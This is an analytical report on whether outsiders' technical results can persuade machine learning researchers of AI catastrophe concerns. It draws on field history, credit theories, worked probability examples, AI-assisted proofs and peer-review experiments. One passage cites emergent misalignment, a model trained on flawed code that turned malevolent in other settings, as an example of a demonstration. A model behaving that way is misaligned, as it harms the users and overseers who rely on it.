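# Can Technical Achievements by Outsiders Win Acceptance for AI Safety Views in Machine Learning?

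## The proposal, the machine learning community, and what acceptance means

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Many of its founders hold the stronger view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and that researchers should change their priorities to prevent it. This report calls that view the safety perspective. Its early advocates were often outside the machine learning (ML) community, meaning the researchers in universities and companies who publish at, review for and follow the main ML conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). That community builds the systems the advocates worry about, but for years few of its members listened to them.

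Most academics wrote off alignment, the work of making AI act in accordance with human values, as "very fringe", David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Harvard, compares the reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. (Transformer covers AI, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much safety research.)

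When Krueger joined Montreal's deep learning group in 2013, it was among the best in the world at training many-layered neural networks. He wondered whether the experts had good reasons not to worry about AI, but he writes in his memoir *Diary of a Doomer* that they mostly had not thought about it. By 2022, according to Ruthenis's *Reshaping the AI Industry*, an essay on how safety advocates might influence the field, most insiders "already know about AI risk and have dismissed it". Such insiders are harder to persuade than people who have never heard the argument, because they need a reason to reconsider it.

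### The strategy as a chain of steps

One proposed reason is a technical achievement. The outsider brings the field something it already respects, and brings the safety argument along with it. Laid out in full, the plan has six steps:

1. An outsider produces a strong engineering or mathematical result.
2. Insiders notice it.
3. They credit the author, instead of putting the result down to luck or to better-known collaborators.
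4. Because of that credit, they listen to the author's safety argument.
5. Some of them come to believe it.
6. Researchers change what they work on, or how they build and release their systems.

The result has to be legible, meaning that ML researchers can check it by their own standards, as they can with a benchmark score, a proof, or an experiment they can rerun. They usually can't check the safety argument this way. So the plan depends on researchers deciding that someone who produced a good result deserves to be believed about other things. An insider can instead use the result, and even admire its author, without taking the author's opinions about catastrophe any more seriously.

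The early steps have a precedent inside the field. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the ML researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning once carried a stigma, and that minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark that the community broadly understood. But doubters thought that neural networks didn't work, and those results were close to direct evidence that they did. A safety advocate who tops a leaderboard has shown skill at building AI, but has not shown that AI is dangerous.

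### How machine learning researchers judge work

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used 45 interviews, archives and a count of topics in 90,000 papers to reconstruct how ML came to decide which results deserve respect. They found that from the 1950s to the 1980s, AI had no agreed way of telling good work from bad. The main American funder, the defence research agency DARPA, followed the maxim "Fund people, not projects". Edward Feigenbaum, whom DARPA funded, later described the complaint of those left out, which was that there was an "in" group that included students of a few famous professors. The field attracted money with promises and lost it when those promises failed in the late 1980s. DARPA then tied its support to narrow tasks with measured results.

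The tool for that reform was the benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem that specifies what to predict, a standard dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by their scores. In the MNIST benchmark, for instance, a model learns from labelled images of handwritten digits, researchers measure its accuracy on images held back from training, and the leaderboard ranks it against other models.

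Koch and Peterson call this formal evaluation, and contrast it with the organic evaluation found in most basic science. Under organic evaluation, a few reviewers accept a paper, and then the whole field decides over months or years whether to build on it, weighing novelty, robustness, cost and much else. Formal evaluation reduces all of that to one number, available at once. This partly helps outsiders, because a score counts the same whoever submits it, and Koch and Peterson credit clear metrics with letting the field take in new talent quickly. But the number measures predictive accuracy, and there is no leaderboard for the claim that a future system might escape human control.

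Narrow standards have pushed out insiders' work too. Methods such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks faded rapidly after the deep learning boom of about 2014. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, relays the suggestion that benchmarks helped cause this decline, because deep learning could reliably score higher with more scale.

In the ICML paper *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) describes two dominant ways of earning credit in the field: building a system that beats a benchmark and proving a theorem about an idealised model. Diaz-Rodriguez also criticises a "complexity premium", in which reviewers take large models, elaborate training and intricate theory as signs of depth, so that a simple idea tested on modest equipment struggles to get attention. The paper argues for reform and does not measure reviewers' behaviour, but if it is even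 roughly right, an outsider's cheap and clever result starts at a disadvantage to a company's expensive one.

The form of a problem matters, as does the form of a solution. Ruthenis writes that the industry cares about easily measured success, research directions that split into separate pieces, and profit, and that alignment research in 2022 offered none of these. A commenter on the essay thought the field underrated even the practical side of alignment, such as better human supervision of models, and blamed poor marketing, a lack of benchmarks and datasets, the need for human subjects, and the computing cost.

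The machine learning community is even less receptive to arguments about systems that do not exist yet. Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* (2022), an ML researcher's series of posts on future risks, describes two ways of thinking about them. The Engineering approach is to look at faults in present systems and work out which will get worse. The Philosophy approach is to reason about the limit of very advanced systems, often through thought experiments such as a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Both approaches lead to the conclusion that systems with the wrong objectives are a growing problem, but only Philosophy leads to confidence that the problem could be existential. Steinhardt put the median ML researcher's sympathy for Philosophy at about 0%. A comment under a later post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, estimates that the field by default makes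 predictions with 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, while Steinhardt would prefer closer to an even split.

These figures are one researcher's impressions, but the attitude makes sense given the field's history. The speech recognition scientist John Makhoul told Koch and Peterson that after the collapse of the 1980s, "AI" became a dirty word because of overhyping. The field had reformed itself to get away from bold talk about future machines with no measurement behind it, and a warning about superintelligence can sound a lot like the old promises.

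Some of this has changed since 2022. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that ML researchers now read most important work as preprints and have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it opens. An unknown author can therefore reach readers before a conference accepts the work. Producing the result has become harder, however. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Safety has also become fashionable. Saphra calls it a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with safety mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Outsiders now seldom have to explain why anyone would study safety, but it is a separate task to persuade colleagues that catastrophe is a serious possibility and should change their own plans.

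### Degrees of being an outsider

An outsider lacks some or all of the training, job, publication record and contacts by which a field recognises its members. Few people lack all four, and the strategy means something different depending on which ones a person lacks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky comes close to the pure case. He is a self-taught writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute some 25 years ago and argued for his views in online essays and a long Harry Potter fan fiction. Many prominent safety researchers credit that writing with bringing them into the field, so it had an effect, but largely by recruiting new people.

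Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, and when his book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, ML researchers often dismissed it as "philosophy", Krueger recalls in the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*. Stuart Russell was a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the main AI textbook, but even he was treated as an outsider to machine learning, the branch of AI that was gaining ground. People around Krueger wrote him off as a man of "good old-fashioned AI", the methods that came before machine learning.

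Researchers at nonprofits are harder to classify as insiders or outsiders. Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests the abilities of leading models, work outside both universities and the large companies. They have less prestige and computing power than a company laboratory. But METR's founder and several of its staff came from such laboratories and brought their skills and contacts. A success by METR is some evidence for the strategy, but little evidence of what someone without ties to the field could achieve.

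Some of the distance between safety researchers and the ML community is self-imposed. Transformer reports that when Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in ML venues, he heard three answers: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write ML papers, and they were too busy. The field's indifference was therefore not entirely a judgment of their work, since they never presented some of it in a form that anyone in the field would read.

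A safety-minded employee of a company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind may hold unpopular opinions, but otherwise has everything an outsider lacks: a position, colleagues, computing power, and an employer whose papers are widely read. If the employee's method spreads, that is only weak evidence that the strategy works, since insiders would have noticed the result anyway and may have adopted it because it makes a better product. The employer also influences the message. One former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications. Such cases are more informative when they fail, because if a respected insider's achievement doesn't win acceptance for the safety argument, a stranger's probably won't either.

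Krueger's own experience suggests this, at least for the early years. He belonged to a leading group, but when he told his labmates over drinks that superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy.

### Five grades of acceptance

Much disagreement over whether safety advocates have won "acceptance" comes from people using the word to mean different things. Most of these meanings fall into five grades.

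1. Being heard. *Superintelligence* reached this grade. It annoyed nearly all AI researchers, by Krueger's account, but the press coverage made them feel they had to answer it, and one email thread in his research group ran to 66 replies.
2. Being published. In 2016 a top ML conference held its first workshop on AI safety, which brought the subject some legitimacy.
3. Having one's method adopted. From about 2020 developers took up alignment methods because these made large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, do what users asked.
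4. Having one's argument believed. In 2021 and 2022 professors who had been in the field as long as Krueger began coming to him with serious worries about extinction.
5. Changing what researchers do. The rush of applicants to MATS is a modest example. It shows newcomers choosing safety work, and says nothing about established researchers giving up other plans.

The grades do not have to come together or in order, and the clearest gap is between the third and the fourth. According to the third part of *Diary of a Doomer*, the field accepted alignment as a core technical problem once language models had made it commercially valuable, and most researchers came to grant that the problem was real but denied that it threatened human survival. Krueger adds that advocates had sanitised the version of safety that entered the mainstream by removing the talk of extinction.

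Researchers may also fail to act on their beliefs. Ruthenis imagines that someone solves alignment tomorrow, but the solution adds 10% to the computing cost of training a model. Even a researcher who sincerely thinks AI is dangerous might skip it on a busy day, or put it off until the models seem threatening enough. Whether researchers would use such a solution is a stricter test of the fifth grade than the number of applicants.

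Much of this history rests on Krueger's memory, and he is not a neutral witness. He later initiated the 2023 public statement in which leading AI experts acknowledged a risk of extinction. In *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece published in New Scientist in April 2023, he was still asking why many researchers dismissed that risk. But his account includes setbacks for his own side, such as the several times he wrongly thought its view was going mainstream.

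### The alternatives

Technical achievement is only one way to move a field. Ruthenis's essay sorts the options into five groups. Advocates can appeal directly to researchers and the heads of laboratories. They can leave the argument aside and offer insiders better pay, better career prospects or more interesting problems. They can put outside pressure on the field through the public and governments. They can find safety research that suits the field's present tastes. Finally, they can try to change those tastes.

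Each approach has a weakness. Drawing on research on public opinion, Ruthenis argues that direct persuasion works poorly on people who know a subject well, and that a failed attempt makes the next one harder. Specialists respond better to framing, which changes the weight they give to things they already believe. Career incentives may attract people entering the field but probably not its leading figures. Public pressure can produce bad laws, and it antagonises the researchers whom the other approaches need. Ruthenis is most hopeful about research that fits the field's tastes. The obvious candidate is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. But safety work can also make AI more powerful, and *What just happened?* argues that it did so on a large scale.

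The outsider's strategy combines elements of two of these groups. Like the fourth group, it offers work that the field already values. In Ruthenis's version of that approach, researchers pursue interpretability because they find it useful, and this improves safety without anyone having to change their mind about extinction. That plan can succeed with only the third grade of acceptance. The outsider's strategy uses the work as a credential for a direct appeal, so it needs at least the fourth grade, and it faces the difficulty of persuading experts who have already said no.

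Ruthenis is unsure whether a technical success would help with that. Ruthenis supposes that a concrete solution in place of "vague prophecies of doom" should bring more credibility, but then asks, "would it, really?" There may also be no clean solution to show. If progress in deep learning comes from untidy tinkering, a real advance in safety could be a set of fiddly adjustments that improve the odds somewhat and need retuning for every model, and it would be hard to impress anyone with that.

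One idea in the essay does not depend on transferring credibility. Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, has suggested that if it became normal to understand part of one's model, the parts nobody understood would start to look alarming. Similarly, someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger one, but after watching an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice when the analysis was missing. The result would change how insiders see their own work, whether or not they trust the person who produced it. Ruthenis could not tell in 2022 whether the idea was sound, and guessed that interpretability was not yet advanced enough to try it.

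## Why a technical result might lend weight to an argument

It can be sensible to listen more closely to an outsider who has produced a sound proof or a high benchmark score, even though neither is evidence that AI is dangerous. Researchers receive far more arguments than they can study, so they need a quick way to decide which authors to read. *Why don’t most AI researcher engage with Less Wrong?*, a post on the online forum where Yudkowsky published many of his essays, says that academics can't puzzle through every blog, so they treat publication as a first screening and want to see code or precise mathematics. The post adds that the person who gave the safety talk at one major ML conference had a solid record of making AI more capable.

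### Four theories of credit

The simplest explanation comes from economics. In 1973 Michael Spence showed how a degree could tell an employer something about a job applicant even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people found the degree easier to earn than others did. A technical result can signal ability in the same way, but only if a less competent person would have struggled to produce it. A training run that cost millions of dollars may only show that its author had rich backers. On this theory, an outsider with one strong result gains credibility as soon as insiders have checked it, and gains the most if hardly anyone else could have produced it.

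In 1958 the psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed that people build up "idiosyncrasy credit" with a group by showing competence and following its customs, and use it up when they depart from those customs. A member with plenty of credit can say things that would get a newcomer thrown out. One strong result gives an outsider some credit, but the outsider has no history of following the customs, and telling colleagues that their life's work could kill everyone uses up a lot of credit. The theory suggests that an outsider would do better to join the field, contribute for some years and dissent later.

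The Less Wrong post recommends much the same thing. Its author imagines petitioning aristocrats who scoff at the proposal and at the author's clothes and curtsey. The author would resent this, but would learn to curtsey and study the political system in case the aristocrats were right that the plan couldn't work. Following a field's customs can therefore improve an argument as well as its reception. The drawback is that someone who has spent years earning credit is no longer much of an outsider.

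The sociologist Robert Merton's theory of cumulative advantage is less encouraging for outsiders. Merton argued in 1968 that scientists give a famous colleague more credit than an unknown one for comparable work, and that recognition brings resources and attention that lead to more recognition. An outsider's result should therefore count for less than the same result from a leading laboratory, and if the outsider has a well-known co-author, readers will tend to credit the co-author. But the same process could help an outsider later, if a first success brings a job or collaborators that make a second one easier.

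Thomas Gieryn's idea of boundary work (1983) concerns the line scientists draw between science and everything else. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (Tao and Varshney, 2021) applies the idea to ML and describes an earlier case from nanotechnology. The earliest groups in nanotechnology initially widened the field's definition, and service providers, entrepreneurs and university scientists then claimed membership as money became available. When the early groups felt their identity and resources were under threat, they narrowed the definition again and policed who belonged.

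On this theory, a field can accept an outsider's theorem and still treat the outsider's argument as not part of the field, as ML researchers treated *Superintelligence* when they dismissed it as "philosophy". A better theorem wouldn't change that, because they weren't objecting to the author's ability. The nanotechnology case also suggests that the field's money and self-image affect which arguments it excludes.

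### A worked example

Of the four theories, only the signalling theory assumes that insiders are impartial, so it gives a rough idea of how much credibility a technical result should lend to an argument. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a researcher reads a warning about AI by an unknown author and thinks there is a 10% chance that the author is a reliable judge of the subject. The author then produces an impressive result. The researcher believes that a reliable judge would have a 50% chance of producing such a result, and anyone else a 2% chance. Out of 1,000 unknown authors, 100 are reliable, and 50 of those produce the result. Of the 900 others, 18 do. So 50 of the 68 authors with a result are reliable, and the researcher should now think there is about a 74% chance that this author is reliable.

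The safety argument gains less. Suppose that a reliable judge's argument is right 30% of the time, and another author's 5% of the time. The researcher's belief in the argument is:

P(argument is right) = P(reliable) × 0.30 + P(not reliable) × 0.05

This comes to 7.5% before the result and about 23% after it. The researcher now considers the argument about three times as likely to be correct, but still thinks it is probably wrong. Even so, a 23% chance that a warning of catastrophe is correct may be a strong reason to change one's plans.

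More results of the same kind soon add little. A second, equally impressive and independent result would raise belief in the author's reliability to about 99%, but belief in the argument to only 29.6%. Such results alone can never raise it above 30%, because even an author known for certain to be reliable is right only 30% of the time on such questions. To go higher, the researcher has to examine the argument itself or look at evidence about AI.

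The 30% depends on the contestable assumption that people who can produce strong technical results are also better at judging whether AI is dangerous. If reliable judges of AI were right about catastrophe only 10% of the time, the same result would raise belief in the argument from 5.5% to less than 9%. A researcher who thinks engineering and forecasting are largely separate skills can therefore admire the result and reasonably keep almost the same view of the argument.

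### When AI produces the result

The example is also sensitive to the 0.02 chance that someone without good judgement produces an impressive result anyway. Suppose AI tools raise it to 0.25. Then 225 of the 900 unreliable authors have an impressive result, as do the same 50 reliable ones. Belief in the author's reliability reaches only 18%, and belief in the argument about 9.5%, barely above where it started. The tools presumably help reliable judges too, but even if 90% of them succeeded, belief in the argument would only reach 12%. The effect is determined by the ratio of the reliable authors' chance of success to the unreliable authors' chance, which has fallen from 25 to between 2 and 4.

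Something like this happened in mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. In August, according to *Minimum Spanning Tree*, an entry in an online list of open problems, the fastest proven method for finding one without random choices was still Bernard Chazelle's from 2000. It was very slightly slower than linear time, meaning time proportional to the number of links. On 23 November, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, presented a method that runs in linear time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, relays their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they verified, simplified and clarified them.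 A few years earlier the paper would have been powerful evidence of the three researchers' ability, but they now tell readers not to take it that way.

Liam Price is closer to the outsider the proposal describes. He was 23 and had no advanced mathematical training when he solved a 60-year-old problem of Paul Erdős's with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. According to the press report, which SoylentNews reposted, the insight came from the model, and the mathematicians Terence Tao and Jared Lichtman shortened the proof, whose raw form Lichtman called "quite poor". If Price had also held strong views on AI risk, his result would have given Tao and Lichtman little reason to take those views more seriously.

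A result also no longer shows that its author had a rare idea. Scientific American describes two groups submitting proofs of the same result on the same day, both crediting GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. A member of each group had heard the question posed at the same institute earlier that month. Sometimes the author's advantage is early access to a model. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, David Turturian, a recent MIT graduate at a start-up, proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing with Anthropic's Fable 5.2. He had the model before its public release.

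Experts still give people some credit for results obtained with AI. After the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Steven Strogatz called them "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse" (quoted in Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*). Some authors now state who did what. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) reports that its author chose the question and had a proof for a special case, and that GPT-6 Astra extended the proof to all networks and then found the argument behind the much stronger final bound. In *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 discovered the initial results, and the authors simplified them, checked them and took full responsibility. Readers can learn something about the authors from these statements, but much less than they could once have learned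 from the theorems alone.

Disclosure doesn't solve the problem for people who work unaided. The mathematician Thomas Koberda (2026), in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, points out that readers usually can't tell from a finished proof how it was produced, so a new theorem is no longer reliable evidence of human work, even when its author didn't use AI. He adds that it may take little expertise to get a sophisticated argument from a model, but years of training to find the flaw in it. Max Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, compares people who get arguments this way to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of a win or two draws, but nobody could judge the novice's skill from the results.

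Mathematicians disagree about what should replace the theorem as evidence. Qi Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would credit only what standard AI tools cannot reproduce, such as the choice of problem or a decisive reformulation, even if a person did the rest by hand. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Timothy Gowers would give more credit to people who explain machine results than to those who generate them. Tao has made a similar proposal, but Weinreich doubts that checking large numbers of AI-written papers will ever be prestigious. Weinreich also notes that Tao's own explanation of one AI result reported thoughts he had obtained from AI. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want hiring to rely less on papers alone and more on talks, oral examination and collaboration.

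That last proposal would probably restore much of the lost information, since it is hard to answer an expert's questions for an hour about a proof you don't understand. But it suits people who already get invited to give talks. Insiders also have colleagues who know how they think, and often a record from before the tools existed. An outsider may have only the result, so outsiders are hurt most when results lose value.

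Strong results are also easier to overlook. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson describes OpenAI releasing 372 results in one day, hardly any of which a human had yet understood. Automated submissions have led several journals to stop considering new manuscripts, according to *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026). In another post, which Freedom Bunker (2026) quotes, Aaronson says he had to remind himself that a theorem had happened, even though it would have been among the best of 2025 in his field.

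These cases come from neighbouring fields, but ML rewards theorems too, and its researchers know as well as anyone what the models can do.

### Three links between result and argument

A technical result unrelated to the argument, such as a theorem about spanning trees by someone who warns about superintelligence, can lend it weight only through what the result reveals about its author. Jacob Tsimerman, who received the Fields Medal in July 2026, is an extreme example. He has voiced concern about how AI might destroy the world, and Weinreich first learned of his views on AI from family members, so his views had spread well beyond the mathematics profession. The medal presumably helped him to be heard, but it provides no information about AI, and anyone who doubts that mathematical talent carries over to forecasting can disregard it.

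A useful tool that grew out of the argument is somewhat better evidence. If a worry about uncontrollable AI leads someone to look for a new training method, and the method works, the worry has at least led to a real technical problem. But false theories can also lead to useful tools. Alchemists, for example, improved laboratory methods while trying to make gold. Suppose the search had a 60% chance of producing something useful if the argument is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. Leaving the author's reputation aside, success would raise belief in the argument from 7.5% to about 11%. Users can also value the tool without accepting the argument, as many ML researchers did with alignment methods.

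The result supports the argument most directly when it demonstrates something the argument predicts. The argument implies that AI systems will behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and when someone creates those conditions, the behaviour appears. In emergent misalignment, for instance, a model trained on flawed code began to behave malevolently in other settings. If the behaviour has probability 0.8 when the argument is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, one demonstration raises belief in the argument from 7.5% to about 24%, roughly as much as the impressive but unrelated feat did. A second, independent demonstration would raise it to 56%, because the 30% ceiling applied only to evidence about the author. Who did the work also matters much less, because an experiment that others can repeat is just as informative if a novice designed it with an AI model's help.

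Those probabilities overstate how much the demonstration supports the advocate's view. A critic who thinks that present AI is unreliable would also expect models to misbehave in a laboratory, so the misbehaviour is weak evidence for the advocate's view over the critic's. A good demonstration needs an outcome that the advocate expects and the critic doesn't, and it helps to announce the expectation beforehand. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) gives the example of general relativity, which accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Physicists still wanted a real prediction, and in 1919 observers at a solar eclipse tested the theory's prediction that starlight passing the Sun would bend by twice the Newtonian estimate.

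### The case against asking for credentials

Yudkowsky objects to demanding achievements from people before taking them seriously. In *Hero Licensing* (2017), a dialogue he wrote mostly in 2014, his younger self is starting a Harry Potter story and gives himself a 10% chance of spectacular success. A critic, Pat Modesto, puts the chance at 0.1% and asks what feats of writing could justify the higher figure. The younger Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license". He thinks Pat is asking for proof that he already has enough status to attempt something above his station.

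Part of Yudkowsky's complaint is that almost nobody can satisfy Pat in advance, including the people who will go on to succeed, so failing to satisfy Pat is weak evidence that someone will fail. Pat's estimates also follow an author's standing among fans suspiciously closely. Yudkowsky would rather people looked at the work. He says that once he has read the best competing stories, the number of rivals no longer matters to him. By the same reasoning, a researcher who has examined a safety argument carefully should care much less about its author's record. People who must keep defending their right to attempt a project also have less attention for the project and find it harder to change course.

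The story did become the most reviewed of more than 500,000 works of Harry Potter fan fiction on its site. But Yudkowsky picked this example after he knew the outcome, and fiction is an unusually favourable case, since readers can tell whether they like a story by reading it. He concedes in the dialogue that physics is different, and that nobody can realistically become a great physicist without working alongside others. He also makes some use of credentials himself. He writes that one hidden purpose of his earlier essays was to give readers a token of good faith for the techniques he couldn't explain.

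A common reply is that anyone capable of a major contribution could first produce something smaller that others can check. Einstein worked in a patent office in 1905, but he completed a doctoral thesis that year and published his new theories in a form that physicists could assess. Critics can make this reply without snobbery, because if able people can usually produce such a result, the lack of one is also evidence about a person's ability.

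However, a technical result, or the lack of one, may be weak evidence. With the original numbers in the worked example, producing no result lowers the chance that an author is reliable from 10% to 5%, but lowers belief in the argument only from 7.5% to about 6%. Even that assumes the author tried, and some safety researchers have never written for ML venues. Small, checkable results are also likely to be the easiest to produce with AI tools, so having one is now weaker evidence about its author than it was when people first made this reply. The exception is a small experiment that tests the author's own argument. Yudkowsky's dialogue gives a reason to announce the expected outcome first, which is that hindsight makes it hard for people to be as impressed by a prediction they hear about only after it has come true.

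## Experiments on how experts treat unknown authors and unfamiliar ideas

Merton's theory predicts that reviewers will be harder on an unknown author's paper than on the same paper by a famous author. Researchers can test this by hiding authors' names from some reviewers and showing them to others. In single-blind review, reviewers can see who wrote a paper, but the authors don't know who is reviewing it. In double-blind review, neither knows who the other is.

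### Famous names and unknown ones

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared single-blind and double-blind reviewing at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations, and assigned each of the 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. They used the blinded reviewers' scores as a measure of quality to check whether the other reviewers favoured certain authors among equally good papers.

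Having a famous author, meaning someone with at least 100 publications and three earlier papers at the conference, multiplied a paper's odds of a favourable review by 1.63. The multiplier was 1.58 for an author at a top-50 university and 2.10 for one at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. In the researchers' model, a paper of average quality with none of the features they tracked had about a 14% chance of a favourable review. A famous author raised this to about 21%. An author at one of those four companies raised it to about 25%, roughly the same gain as improving an average paper enough to rank in the top fifth.

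These reviewers bid for papers, so those who saw authors' names could choose work by people whose earlier papers they liked. The experiment also ended before the committee discussed the papers, so it measured reviewers' recommendations, not final decisions. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) varied the author name shown on a single manuscript. The manuscript was a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42 citations. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review it and received 534 reports. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw neither. The fairest comparison is among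 the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, and who learned the author's name, if at all, only when they opened the manuscript.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Seeing Smith's name also led reviewers to give higher ratings on whether the data supported the paper's conclusions, although all reviewers had the same data and conclusions. So the name seems to have affected how reviewers read the evidence, as well as how much benefit of the doubt they gave the author.

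Inoua's disadvantage was less clear when the invitation included his name. Reviewers who accepted that invitation were more lenient, and their recommendations did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who saw no name. Smith still did better than an unnamed author. People were also more likely to agree to review when the invitation named him (39% of those who replied, compared with 31% when it named no one).

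Both experiments support the idea that experts give a new claim more credit because of its author's past work. But that past work was a long career in the same field as the new claim. Neither experiment included an unknown author with one strong result, which is the case that matters for the outsider's strategy. Inoua was not much of an outsider, since he had a research post and had written the paper with a Nobel laureate. Huber and colleagues also used only one manuscript, and the name might have mattered less on a paper with more obvious merits or faults.

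Estimates of how much status matters vary across studies. Tomkins and colleagues compared their estimate of the advantage of fame with three earlier ones, and theirs was the smallest. Evidence about institutions is more mixed. Tomkins and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors at the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked institutions did about equally well under both systems, and authors outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes a survey in which 899 public health professors rated abstracts that carried different affiliations. One abstract did better with an affiliation in a high-income country, but the results for the other three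 were inconclusive. *The present and future of peer review*, a review of the research, concludes that such biases depend heavily on context.

### Credit earned in another field

An outsider's reputation usually comes from mathematics, physics or another part of computer science. Seeber and Bacchelli (2017), in *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, considered whether reviewers who see that a newcomer has a strong record elsewhere might trust the paper more, or might distrust someone from a different community.

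A study of 21,535 papers at 71 major computer science conferences compared single-blind review, in which reviewers can see authors' names, with double-blind review, in which they can't. After adjustment for each conference's age, size and reputation, the odds that an accepted paper came from newcomers to the conference were 1.5 times as high under double-blind review, and 1.64 times as high for newcomers who had published a lot elsewhere in computer science. A record made elsewhere in the field therefore seems to have counted for little when reviewers could see the names.

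That would be bad news for anyone who hopes to impress ML researchers with a theorem from another subject. But the conferences chose their own review systems, and Seeber and Bacchelli had no data on rejected papers, so newcomers may have submitted more often to double-blind conferences. The study also found no difference for people with few publications in computer science overall, although its cut-off of 41 publications for the most prolific co-author is far too high to identify real outsiders.

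### What blind review takes away

The main ML conferences use double-blind review, which helps an outsider with the first technical result, because reviewers can't mark a paper down for having an unknown author. But if the same person submits a safety argument a year later, the reviewers don't know about the earlier success either, so it can't count in the argument's favor.

Reviewers can sometimes guess who wrote an anonymous paper. Tomkins and colleagues describe software that identified who wrote such papers 40–50% of the time, and about 80% of the time for people with at least 100 earlier papers. Many authors also post their work online before review. In 2016 NeurIPS allowed this and asked reviewers "not to actively look for such submissions". *The role of author identities in peer review* also cites an observational study of ICLR, another main conference, that found bias in favour of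 authors from top-ranked institutions. Well-known people therefore probably keep some of their advantage under double-blind review, while someone with a single success is harder to recognise.

Earned status should help more where names are visible, as they are on preprints, in job applications and in invitations to speak. Huber and colleagues found that more people agreed to review the laureate's paper, which is probably relevant here because a safety advocate first needs people to start reading. An outsider who succeeds in those settings could be widely heard without the argument passing a conference's review.

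### Unfamiliar ideas

Reviewers who don't know an author's name can still see that an idea is unfamiliar. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied this at an American medical school that was awarding grants for research on hormone-related disease. They randomly assigned 150 short proposals among 142 accomplished researchers, with about 14 evaluators per proposal, and collected 2,130 scores. The evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it.

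Boudreau and colleagues measured an evaluator's distance from a proposal by comparing its subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own publications. Evaluators whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower, on a ten-point scale, than those whose work was furthest away. The researchers assigned proposals to evaluators at random, so this difference can't be due to weaker proposals going to closer experts. They think the best explanation is that close experts notice more faults. An outsider who submits a benchmark result to ML specialists should expect this kind of scrutiny.

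The researchers measured novelty by counting the pairs of a proposal's keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals scored worst, about 2.7 points below the least novel in the main model. But a little novelty raised a proposal's score, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth.

The evidence about novelty is weaker than the evidence about distance, because experimenters cannot randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else about it the same. The researchers adjusted for the authors' publications and citations, the length of the proposals and other features, but could not rule out that very novel projects really do turn out worse on average. If evaluators do undervalue novelty, though, hiding names or averaging more opinions will not correct the error, because the evaluators all err in the same direction.

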